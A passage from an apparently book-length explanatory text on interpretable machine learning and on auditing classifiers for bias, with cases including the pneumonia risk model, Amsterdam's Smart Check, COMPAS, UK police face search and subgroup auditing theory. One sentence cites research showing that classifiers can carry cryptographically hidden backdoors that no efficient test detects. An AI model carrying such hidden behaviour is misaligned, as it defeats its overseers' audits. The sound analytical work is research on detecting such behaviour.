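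The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and knew several ways to correct it. They still rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have had a low death rate because they were treated aggressively. The team instead used logistic regression (a weighted sum fitted with logistic loss). That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

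Caruana and colleagues later fitted a sum of 46 curves and 10 pair terms to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. This model ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor with probability 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the best opaque method they tried and 0.843 for logistic regression. They did not retrain a neural network, but the earlier networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would make them roughly as good as this model.

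The asthma pattern reappeared, along with two other suspicious terms that the 1990s team had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, possibly because such patients got earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered zero for every normal heart rate.

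An expert can remove the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Retraining without the asthma feature may work less well. Caruana and colleagues warn that this would change the curves for features correlated with asthma. Chronic lung disease, for example, might take over some of asthma's effect.

The case is strong evidence that readable models can expose faults nobody was looking for. But people noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, and they might not question a curve that is wrong in the direction they expect. Large models are also hard to check in full. The same team's model of hospital readmissions had more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the six that raised the risk most for each of three patients.

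### Testing the claim about accuracy

Rudin supports her second premise with a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose organisers asked for an opaque model and an explanation of it. A readable additive model performed as well as the opaque ones and won a prize. In a project on New York's electrical grid, she found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models and then correcting the data improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did.

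She also gives a theoretical reason to look for a readable model. If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model, though this isn't guaranteed. Singh and Castillo's short scoring rules for Catalan prisons fit her expectation, since they were more accurate than the system in use.

The premise holds less well on other tabular datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with missed cases and false alarms. On five of them, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.05 of the best opaque model. On the other two, it scored 0.10 and 0.19 lower. The paper's own method closes most of the 0.19 gap, but it uses a neural network with a sparse autoencoder, so its readability depends on naming the features well. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*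 (2026), additive models compete well with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy when combinations of many features matter most.

### Counting the roots of a polynomial

The importance of feature choice is clearest in a mathematical task where people know which features matter. In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026) generated 40,000 polynomials of degree five. The models had to predict from the coefficients whether each polynomial has one, three or five real roots, the points where its curve meets zero. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the three classes. Guessing would give 33%.

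| Input | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients only | 59.9% | 84.3% |
| With the count of sign changes | 84.2% | 89.9% |

The extra feature counts how often the curve's height changes sign from one turning point to the next. Each change means the curve must cross zero between those two points. The best tree learned to predict one root for no changes, three roots for one change, and five for two or more.

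This rule is short enough to check by hand, and it has a mistake. Suppose a curve comes up from far below zero and its heights at four turning points are negative, negative, positive and negative. The sign changes twice, so the tree predicts five roots. But the curve crosses zero only three times, twice between turning points and once on its final climb. Finding this kind of mistake by reading a network's weights would be much harder.

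Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub also tried to copy a network into a tree. They trained the network on 63 features they had designed, including the count of sign changes, and then trained a tree to reproduce its answers. The tree gave the same answer as the network on 98.9% of new polynomials, and the count of sign changes accounted for 97.5% of the measured feature importance. The tree therefore showed which of the supplied features was enough to imitate this network. It didn't show how a network classifies polynomials from their coefficients alone, because they had given this network the count of sign changes as an input.

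Other tests suggest that networks given only coefficients learn an approximation. With degree-four polynomials, such a network's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 83.1% when the coefficients were up to ten times larger than in training. Trees that had the exact formula as a feature stayed at 100%. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub did not examine the network's internal features, so they can't exclude the possibility that it learned an exact rule.

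They also tried features based on Sturm's theorem, which gives the exact number of real roots, but trees with those features reached only 62.1%, which is puzzling. The features or the training of the trees may have been flawed, so the exact size of the gaps is somewhat doubtful.

Rudin's claim assumes meaningful features, and raw coefficients describe a polynomial's roots poorly, so the study doesn't refute it. But the study does show how much the claim depends on that assumption. The tree reached the network's original accuracy only after someone supplied the right concept, and a lender may not know which concept its data lack.

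People have no such list of features to supply for photographs. Rudin suggests a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. Early versions were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. The viewer can see which parts the network matched, but the network also learns how to measure similarity, so it may not be clear whether two heads matched because of shape or colour.

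### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Rudin expects possible bias to be much easier to detect and debate in a readable model. Amsterdam tested that expectation with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city preferred an "explainable boosting machine" to more opaque alternatives. Like the pneumonia model, this is a sum of curves. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

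Investigators could ask flagged applicants for bank statements or visit their homes, so a wrong flag did harm even if the applicant later got benefits. The city therefore compared the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, one of several possible measures of bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

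The city responded by reweighting the training data of 3,400 past investigations. Suppose (with invented numbers) that caseworkers had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western files and 40 of 100 Western files as worth investigating. Training can count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a file and each of the 40 as 1.25, so that both groups contribute 50. The other 40 non-Western files then count as 1.25 each, and the other 60 Western files as 0.83. Nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to rely on proxies for it.

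In a new test, the share of wrong flags was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city then ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023.

The gaps returned in the opposite direction. Smart Check wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The project manager said the city couldn't say for certain that the model was not discriminating, and Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have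 found such a biased model very hard to justify.

Lighthouse Reports can partly explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training files were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the threshold for a flag was probably too low. The reversal between groups is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed to the gap between women and men. If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 15% of the women and 12.3% of the men, the margin of error would have been larger than the gap.

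After stopping the pilot, the city returned to caseworkers, who by its own analysis also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist for the city, pointed out that this was also a decision in favour of a biased process.

The model's openness had some value. An advisory council that included welfare recipients persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. Anyone who sees the curve for addresses can ask why moving house should make an applicant look suspicious, just as anyone who reads the rule list for arrests can object to its use of sex.

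But the curve alone isn't enough to work out the model's effect on women. Suppose a model flags everyone with three or more addresses, and half of the women and half of the men it flags have done nothing wrong. If 30% of women and 20% of men have that many addresses, the model wrongly flags 15% of women and 10% of men. Among next year's applicants, the same curve could produce the opposite gap. To measure the gap, someone has to record each applicant's sex and count the errors for women and men separately.

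Even careful counting covers only the groups someone chooses to count. Amsterdam had not compared parents with other applicants. When Lighthouse Reports had the city do so, the results showed that the first model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that the reweighting had widened the gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes.

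## What partiality is, and how to test for it when the group is named

Amsterdam judged Smart Check mainly by the share of each group's applicants whom it wrongly flagged. Other common measures can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same model, so a tester has to choose which measure to use.

Calling a classifier partial requires both a measurement showing that its decisions or errors shift with an attribute and a judgement that the task doesn't justify the shift. A classifier that predicts deaths from pneumonia may give an 80-year-old a much higher risk score than a 30-year-old with the same readings. Few people would call this partiality, because pneumonia is more dangerous in old age. If age shifted a lender's scores as much, the measurement would be the same, but many people would dispute that the task justified the shift.

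US employment law separates these two steps. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that didn't need them. Since then, claimants have first had to show that a requirement screens out one group more than another. The employer can then defend the requirement as related to the job. Under a later statute, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. A search of the Rashomon set could find such an alternative.

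### Rates and pairs

Suppose a lender's classifier flags the applicants it expects to default, and the lender refuses them. Here are invented results for two groups of 1,000 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Approved | 500 | 800 |

Four measures are in common use:

- **Equal selection rates:** each group gets the desired outcome equally often. The lender approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B.
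- **The four-fifths rule:** the lowest selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest. Here the ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which fails.
- **Equal false positive rates:** among people who would repay, the lender refuses the same share of each group. The rates are 100/500 = 20% and 40/800 = 5%.
- **Equal precision:** among the people it flags, the same share of each group would in fact default. This is 400/500 = 80% and 160/200 = 80%.

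So the classifier passes the precision test but fails all the others. The lender can calculate selection rates from its own decisions, but the other two rates depend on what refused applicants would have done, which the lender normally never learns.

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, as a rule of thumb for spotting requirements that need a justification. The rule is crude. If an employer hires eight of ten men and six of ten women, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule, but the gap is only two people. The result also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. Approval rates of 98% and 92% pass easily, although the second group is refused four times as often. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects, but the order did not repeal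 the statute.

A paired test instead measures whether changing one attribute changes the classifier's output. The tester runs each file through the classifier twice, changing only that attribute. Economists had long run similar tests on human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent out fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. A tester can run the same file through a classifier any number of times, whereas an employer would notice two résumés that were identical except for the name.

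Suppose the lender runs 1,000 files twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's. It approves 40 applicants only as men and 15 only as women, and the rest get the same answer both times. If neither sex had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tests. The tester should report both numbers, because a split of 30 and 30 would leave the approval rates equal even though 60 decisions depended on sex.

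Paired tests have limits. A classifier without a field for sex passes automatically if the input has no other sign of sex for the tester to change. Changing a name may also change what it suggests about class or age, so the tester can't always vary one attribute alone. And the result holds only for the setting tested. The language models that Karvonen and Marks examined treated job applicants almost equally until the prompts included realistic details about the employer.

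### Why the rates cannot all be equal

The lender's classifier was equally precise in both groups and flagged 80% of the defaulters in each, but its false positive rate was 20% in one group and 5% in the other. Better engineering could not have avoided this difference at the same levels of precision and detection. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that would default. Let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of defaulters whom the classifier flags, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the precision.

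In a group of N people, the classifier correctly flags p × TPR × N. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, by the definition of precision. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p) × N people who would repay gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

With PPV and TPR both at 0.8, the last two factors multiply to 0.2 in each group. The first factor is 1 for a base rate of 50% and 0.25 for a base rate of 20%, so the false positive rates are 20% and 5%. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to show that a score can't equalise precision and both error rates across groups when base rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly.

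The lender could still equalise the false positive rates by letting another measure differ between the groups. To bring group A's rate down to 5% while keeping its precision at 80%, the classifier would have to catch only 20% of group A's defaulters. If it still caught 80% of them, precision in group A would have to rise to 94%, while group B's stayed at 80%. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would have unequal selection rates, approving 50% of group A and 80% of group B.

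### Who defends which measure

The dispute over COMPAS, the risk score used in US courts, followed this pattern. Both sides had their numbers broadly right but disagreed about which ones mattered. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson et al., 2016) reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the score's precision was about equal for the two groups. On ProPublica's figures, precision was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, and their recorded reoffending rates were 51% and 39% respectively.

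The argument for equal false positive rates starts with the person harmed by the mistake. An applicant in group A who would repay is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that precision is about what to believe of someone, while the balance of errors is about how to treat them, and that fairness is mainly about treatment. She regards unequal error rates as a sign of unfairness, not proof of it.

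Defenders of precision, or of the related requirement that a given risk score mean the same in every group, think error rates are misleading. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines people who each carry a coin whose chance of landing heads is known. In one room, half the people have coins with a 90% chance of heads and half have coins with a 10% chance. In another room, the chances are 60% and 40%. Someone predicts heads for every coin above 50%. Among coins that land tails, the prediction is wrong for 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. Even the precision differs, at 90% and 60%. Yet nobody has been unfair to anyone, and the stated chances are accurate in both rooms.

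This shows that unequal error rates don't prove partiality. It helps the lender less, because the lender doesn't know an applicant's true risk. If the features distinguish good from bad risks well in one group and poorly in another, that may be because the lender chose them with the first group in mind, and it could collect better ones.

Equal selection rates have a different rationale. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler et al., 2016) connects them with the belief that groups don't really differ in the quality that matters, so any gap in the records must come from how people produced them. If police patrol one district more heavily, for example, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct. The formula takes the recorded base rates as given. False positive rates and precision also depend on the recorded labels, so a tester who distrusts those labels can't use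 either measure to settle whether the gap is real.

### Proxies

Deleting the attribute from the input may not help, because the classifier can still respond to a proxy, an input feature or combination of features that carries information about the attribute. When many features are each a weak clue, deleting the few most obvious ones changes little, because the rest can still identify the group together. Suppose two groups are equally large and each of many independent yes-or-no features is "yes" for 60% of one group and 40% of the other. One feature identifies a person's group 60% of the time, but a majority vote of 25 features is right 85% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right 98% of the time.

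Proxies may also be invisible to people. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) trained networks to predict patients' recorded race from their scans. Given X-rays of a random patient from a racial group and a random patient from outside it, the networks rated the first as more likely to belong to the group 91% to 99% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Clinical experts can't do this from the same images. Predictions from body-mass index alone reached only 55%, and predictions from the patients' diseases reached 61%, so neither explains the result. The networks also still did well on heavily degraded images.

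In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) later showed that the networks' predictions of race depended partly on how staff had taken and processed the images. The hip fracture network could similarly identify the scanner. In Lotter's study, correcting for differences in how the images were taken and processed reduced a known tendency of diagnostic networks to miss disease more often in underserved groups.

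Even if a network can be trained to predict race, a diagnostic network may not use it, just as a network may not use everything a probe can find in its activations. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied X-rays, skin images and eye scans, and concluded that disease classifiers do use demographic shortcuts. They could remove the resulting gaps between groups for patients like those in the training data, but the correction often failed at other hospitals. Classifiers that encoded less demographic information tended to have smaller gaps there.

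If the lender also keeps ethnicity out of its records, it can't check for a gap at all.

### The UK police face search

UK police can search about 19 million photographs of people taken into custody, and run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera. Software from the German firm Cognitec scores the picture's similarity to each custody photograph and returns those that score above a threshold. The software is in effect a classifier that sorts pairs of pictures into "same person" and "different people". Raising the threshold has the same effect as lowering the offset.

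The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software for the Home Office. The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. They searched for each volunteer in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database also held a photograph of the volunteer, and the hit rate is the share of these searches that returned the right person. In another 3,914 searches, the database held no photograph of the volunteer, and the false positive identification rate is the share of these that returned anybody.

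| Threshold | Hit rate, all | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

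At a threshold of 0.8, the gap between white subjects and the other two groups is far larger than chance would explain, and so is the gap between Black men and Black women. The average for Black subjects, 5.5%, therefore describes neither Black men nor Black women well. The rate for white subjects, 0.04%, has a standard error as large as the rate itself, so the ratio of 137 between the two rates deserves little weight. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 also shrinks the ratio to about 4, although the difference grows to 39 percentage points.

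Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false positives, but a gap then appeared in the hit rates, which were 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects. Someone who cares only about false suspicion would choose 0.9. The difference in hit rates would matter more when the search is used to find missing people.

A false positive directly harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted picture. The two usually belong to the same group. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if the submitted pictures had the same demographic mix as arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be 9% of these candidates, though they made up only about 1% of the arrests. White men would be 29%, though they made up about 69% of the arrests. The estimate assumes that the database is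 evenly balanced, as it was in the test, but the real one probably isn't.

The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the groups show no difference, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if it has no real consequence for the people affected. The second criterion is lenient because a smaller test will find fewer significant differences in the same software. At a threshold of 0.85, 1.2% of searches for Black women and no searches for white subjects gave a false positive, but the laboratory considered the gaps at that threshold too small to establish that the groups differed.

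### Police chiefs raise the threshold, then lower it

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test in December 2025. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the gaps, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. In a statement carried by DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database defended the return to the old setting as the way to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm".

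That drop is much larger than the laboratory's results suggest. In its test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the rate of correct matches by only seven percentage points. Perhaps most of the lost leads were false, or perhaps security-camera pictures score lower than the volunteers' clear photographs, so a high threshold removes many correct matches too. To find out, the police would have needed to know how many of the lost leads were correct.

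The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. However, the Home Office gives a hit rate of over 99% at the operational setting, and the laboratory's test reached that level only at around 0.8 or below. The Home Office acknowledged that at this setting the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It relied on the rule that a trained operator and then an investigator must check every match by eye. It also said that the police had reissued their guidance, and that it had bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

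The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, said nobody had told it. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and demanded "urgent clarity" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

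### What happened in 2026

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away, after the software matched him to a picture of the suspect. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* reports that police held him for nearly ten hours. His photograph was in the database because of an earlier mistaken arrest. Choudhury, who has a beard, said the suspect had none and looked about ten years younger. The police said officers had compared the pictures by eye. The case shows that a visual check may miss a false match, though one case can't show that the gap between groups caused the error.

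The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports that by August the Home Office and police chiefs had introduced staff training, reports on oversight and assessments of the effect on equality. The regulator was monitoring harm from false matches and reserved the right to act. The inspectorate published its findings in November. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match, and inspectors could not be certain whether the known bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Poor records are probably part of the reason. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only two forces in England and Wales had audited the correct number of searches, and seven had not appointed an auditor.

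The campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that police were still using the software at settings they knew to be biased. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the Home Office now plans to make the replacement, from the company Idemia, available to police in 2027. It also plans a new law and an oversight body that could halt deployments.

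The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports tests of the replacement on the same volunteers. At thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale, it found everyone who was in the database and returned nobody for those who weren't. Gaps reappeared outside that range. At a much higher threshold, hit rates were 97.4% for Asian subjects and 92.5% for Black subjects, so the choice of threshold still matters. The perfect scores also come from a small sample. The volunteers included 60 Black women, and even if none of them produced a false match, up to about 5% of Black women in general might do so.

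### The groups in the test

The laboratory could find the high rate for Black women because it had recruited enough of them, recorded their ethnicity and gender, and reported the two together. It chose Asian, Black and white people because these are the largest groups in the population and in arrest records. It gave no separate rates for the 24 volunteers it classed as "Mixed and Other", and no figures that combine ethnicity with age. Under the government's plan, police would have to show independent evidence that the technology isn't biased by age, gender or race. A face search that often confused people with facial scars could still meet that requirement.

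## Why partiality that nobody has named can escape testing

The test of the police face search could not have revealed a problem with facial scars, because nobody recorded who had them. Partiality can also go undetected when testers have recorded every attribute they need. It may affect a group too small to change the average, or people with a combination of attributes that nobody checked, and checking every combination is also difficult.

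### Small groups in large averages

If one applicant in a thousand has a hyphenated surname, misjudging all of them raises the classifier's error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, far too little to show up in the lender's test. The 2,000 test loans will include about two from such applicants, with a 14% chance of including none.

A classifier's average error rate limits how often it can be wrong about a large group. If the rate is 12%, the classifier can't be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up half of the applicants, but it could be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up less than 12% of them.

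By Hoeffding's inequality, the lender needs about 185 people from a group to estimate that group's error rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% probability. If it picks loans at random, it will need about 185,000 to find that many borrowers with hyphenated surnames. It could avoid most of this work by looking for such borrowers directly, as the National Physical Laboratory did when it recruited enough Black women to measure their error rate, but a tester can only do this for a group that someone has named.

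### A combination that cancels out

Larger groups can escape too. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts exactly the Black men and the white women:

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
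| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier refuses every Black woman and every white man, but a tester who compares only the races or only the sexes finds no difference. If half of the people in each of the four groups would repay a loan, the classifier also refuses the same share of good borrowers from each race and each sex, so comparing error rates by race or by sex would miss the problem too.

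This is the XOR function again, with race and sex in place of the two signatures, so a small network can compute it but no weighted sum can. Kearns and colleagues call the problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The problem can arise without intent, and they found similar but less extreme violations after applying standard learning methods to real data.

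Testing every pair of attributes would catch this example but not more complicated ones. Suppose a classifier accepts people who answer "yes" to an even number of twenty questions, and every combination of answers is equally common. Any group defined by nineteen or fewer of the answers has an acceptance rate of exactly 50%. Acceptance rates differ only between groups defined by all twenty answers, each of which contains less than a millionth of the population. Training is unlikely to produce such a perfect pattern, but the example shows that equal acceptance rates across all small combinations of attributes do not guarantee equal rates across larger ones.

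### Three and a half billion groups

One remedy is to test every combination of attributes. For each of twenty yes-or-no attributes, a group's definition can require "yes", require "no", or ignore the attribute. This gives 3^20 − 1 groups, about 3.5 billion, excluding the one that ignores every attribute and so contains everybody. Computer scientists call such groups conjunctions, because a member has to meet all the requirements.

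Surprisingly, the amount of data is not the main obstacle. As with the bound on training error, the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. About 128,000 records are enough to estimate, for all 3.5 billion groups at once, what share of all applicants belong to the group and were accepted, to within one percentage point. (That margin is still far too wide for a group of one in a thousand.)

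Going from twenty attributes to forty less than doubles the number of records required, but the computation grows much faster. A computer that checked a billion groups a second would finish all the combinations of twenty attributes in about four seconds, but would need roughly 385 years for forty. Testing many attributes therefore requires a way to find the badly treated groups without checking each one.

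### Why auditing is as hard as learning

Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is essentially a learning problem. They give each group a score for how differently the classifier treats it:

(group's share of the population) × (gap between the group's acceptance rate and everyone's)

In the example above, Black men are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points above the average, so their score is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. An auditing algorithm receives records of people's protected attributes, true labels and decisions, but not the classifier's other inputs. If any group in an agreed collection has a score above some level, the algorithm must quickly find a group whose score is above a second level, which may be somewhat lower.

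The learning problem is called weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means no candidate function has to fit the labels perfectly, and "weak" means the algorithm only has to do somewhat better than guessing. If some function in the class has error at most 1/2 − ε, the algorithm must find, in polynomial time and with high probability, a function in the class with error at most 1/2 − ε′. Here ε′ is positive but may be smaller than ε.

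Anyone who can solve the learning problem can also audit a classifier. The tester treats the classifier's decisions as labels and tries to predict them from the protected attributes. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all applicants, but accepts 80% of one group that makes up a fifth of the applicants and therefore 42.5% of everyone else. Predicting "accepted" for the group and "refused" for everyone else is right 62% of the time, which is better than guessing. In general, when a classifier accepts half of all applicants, the accuracy of such a prediction is 1/2 plus twice the product of the group's share of applicants and the gap between its acceptance rate and the average. If the group does worse than average, the tester swaps the two predictions. So a learner that finds a rule with better than even accuracy has also found a group that the classifier treats differently.

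Conversely, a fast auditing algorithm would also be a fast learning algorithm. Suppose someone has a hard learning problem in which half of the labels are positive. She can give the labels to an auditing algorithm as if they were a classifier's decisions. If the algorithm reports a group, membership of that group predicts the labels better than guessing, which is what she wanted.

The theorem also covers error rates. For example, to test whether a lender wrongly refuses some group more often than others, the tester applies the same reasoning only to people who would repay.

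### Hard in the worst case, often easier in practice

Learning theorists have shown that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the learning problem for all data, even when the functions are only conjunctions or weighted sums with a threshold. By the theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can find unfairly treated groups defined by such functions in all data either. This difficulty is separate from the difficulty of reading a network's weights, and it remains even if the tester has unlimited records of the classifier's decisions.

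The other, more encouraging consequence is that a learning method that works on particular data can also audit a classifier on those data, because the equivalence holds for each set of data separately. Engineers routinely get good results from logistic regression and neural networks on problems that are hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary linear regression to audit classifiers that predicted which of 1,994 US communities had high crime rates. The groups were defined by weighted sums of 18 attributes, most of them about race. By penalising the unfairness the auditor found, they obtained classifiers ranging from 12% error with a worst group score of 0.025 to 21% error with a score of zero. Always predicting "low crime" would have given an error of about 30%.

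But the score of zero means only that the regression found no unfairly treated group. The classifier may be fair, or the method may have missed such a group. If an auditor does report a group, anyone can check the result by counting decisions in fresh data.

A guarantee is possible under restrictive conditions. In *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) and study groups defined by whether a weighted sum of the features is above a threshold. They give a polynomial-time method for sums with no offset. If the features are centred on zero, each of these groups contains exactly half of the population. Allowing offsets makes smaller groups possible, but they show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can then guarantee any useful result. The guarantee therefore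 doesn't extend to the small groups that averages already hide.

Nobody has tried to conceal the partiality described so far. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can carry deliberately hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect.

### The group of people the classifier got wrong

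A tester who can consider any group will always find one that the classifier treats badly. The lender's classifier refused 60 people in the test set who repaid. Those 60 people form a group, and the classifier wrongly refused all of them. Every imperfect classifier is "unfair" in this sense to the people it got wrong, so finding such a group adds no information beyond the error rate.

Chance also produces false alarms in more ordinary groups. Suppose a classifier gives everyone the same 50% chance of acceptance, and a tester looks at 1,000 groups of twenty people each. About 21 of the groups will have an acceptance rate of 25% or lower by chance alone, and a newspaper could wrongly report any of them as evidence of bias.

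Kearns and colleagues therefore require the tester to fix the collection of groups beforehand and to limit its VC dimension, so that it can't single out every possible set of people. With enough records, a group that scores badly in the data will then also score badly in the population. Multiplying the gap by the group's size also helps, because gaps in tiny groups are often due to chance. But a group that makes up a thousandth of the population can then never score above 0.001. A tester who ignores scores below 0.01 will ignore every group that makes up less than 1% of the population, however badly the classifier treats it.

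Fixing the collection also brings back part of the original problem, because the tester no longer has to name the group but still has to name the attributes that define it. If none of her twenty attributes records whether a surname has a hyphen, none of the 3.5 billion groups is the group of people with hyphenated surnames. The audit will detect the partiality only if some combination of attributes happens to pick out many of the same people. She can add more attributes, but that makes the search harder and increases the data it needs.

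### Hiring games at 156 employers

Pooling data can hide partiality even when the attribute is as familiar as race. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies pymetrics, a company whose classifiers screen job applicants by how they play online games. The games are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. Pymetrics then uses the classifier to decide whether to recommend each applicant, and the employer is unlikely to consider those it doesn't recommend.

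The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. With all positions pooled, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the pooled results pass the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled data.

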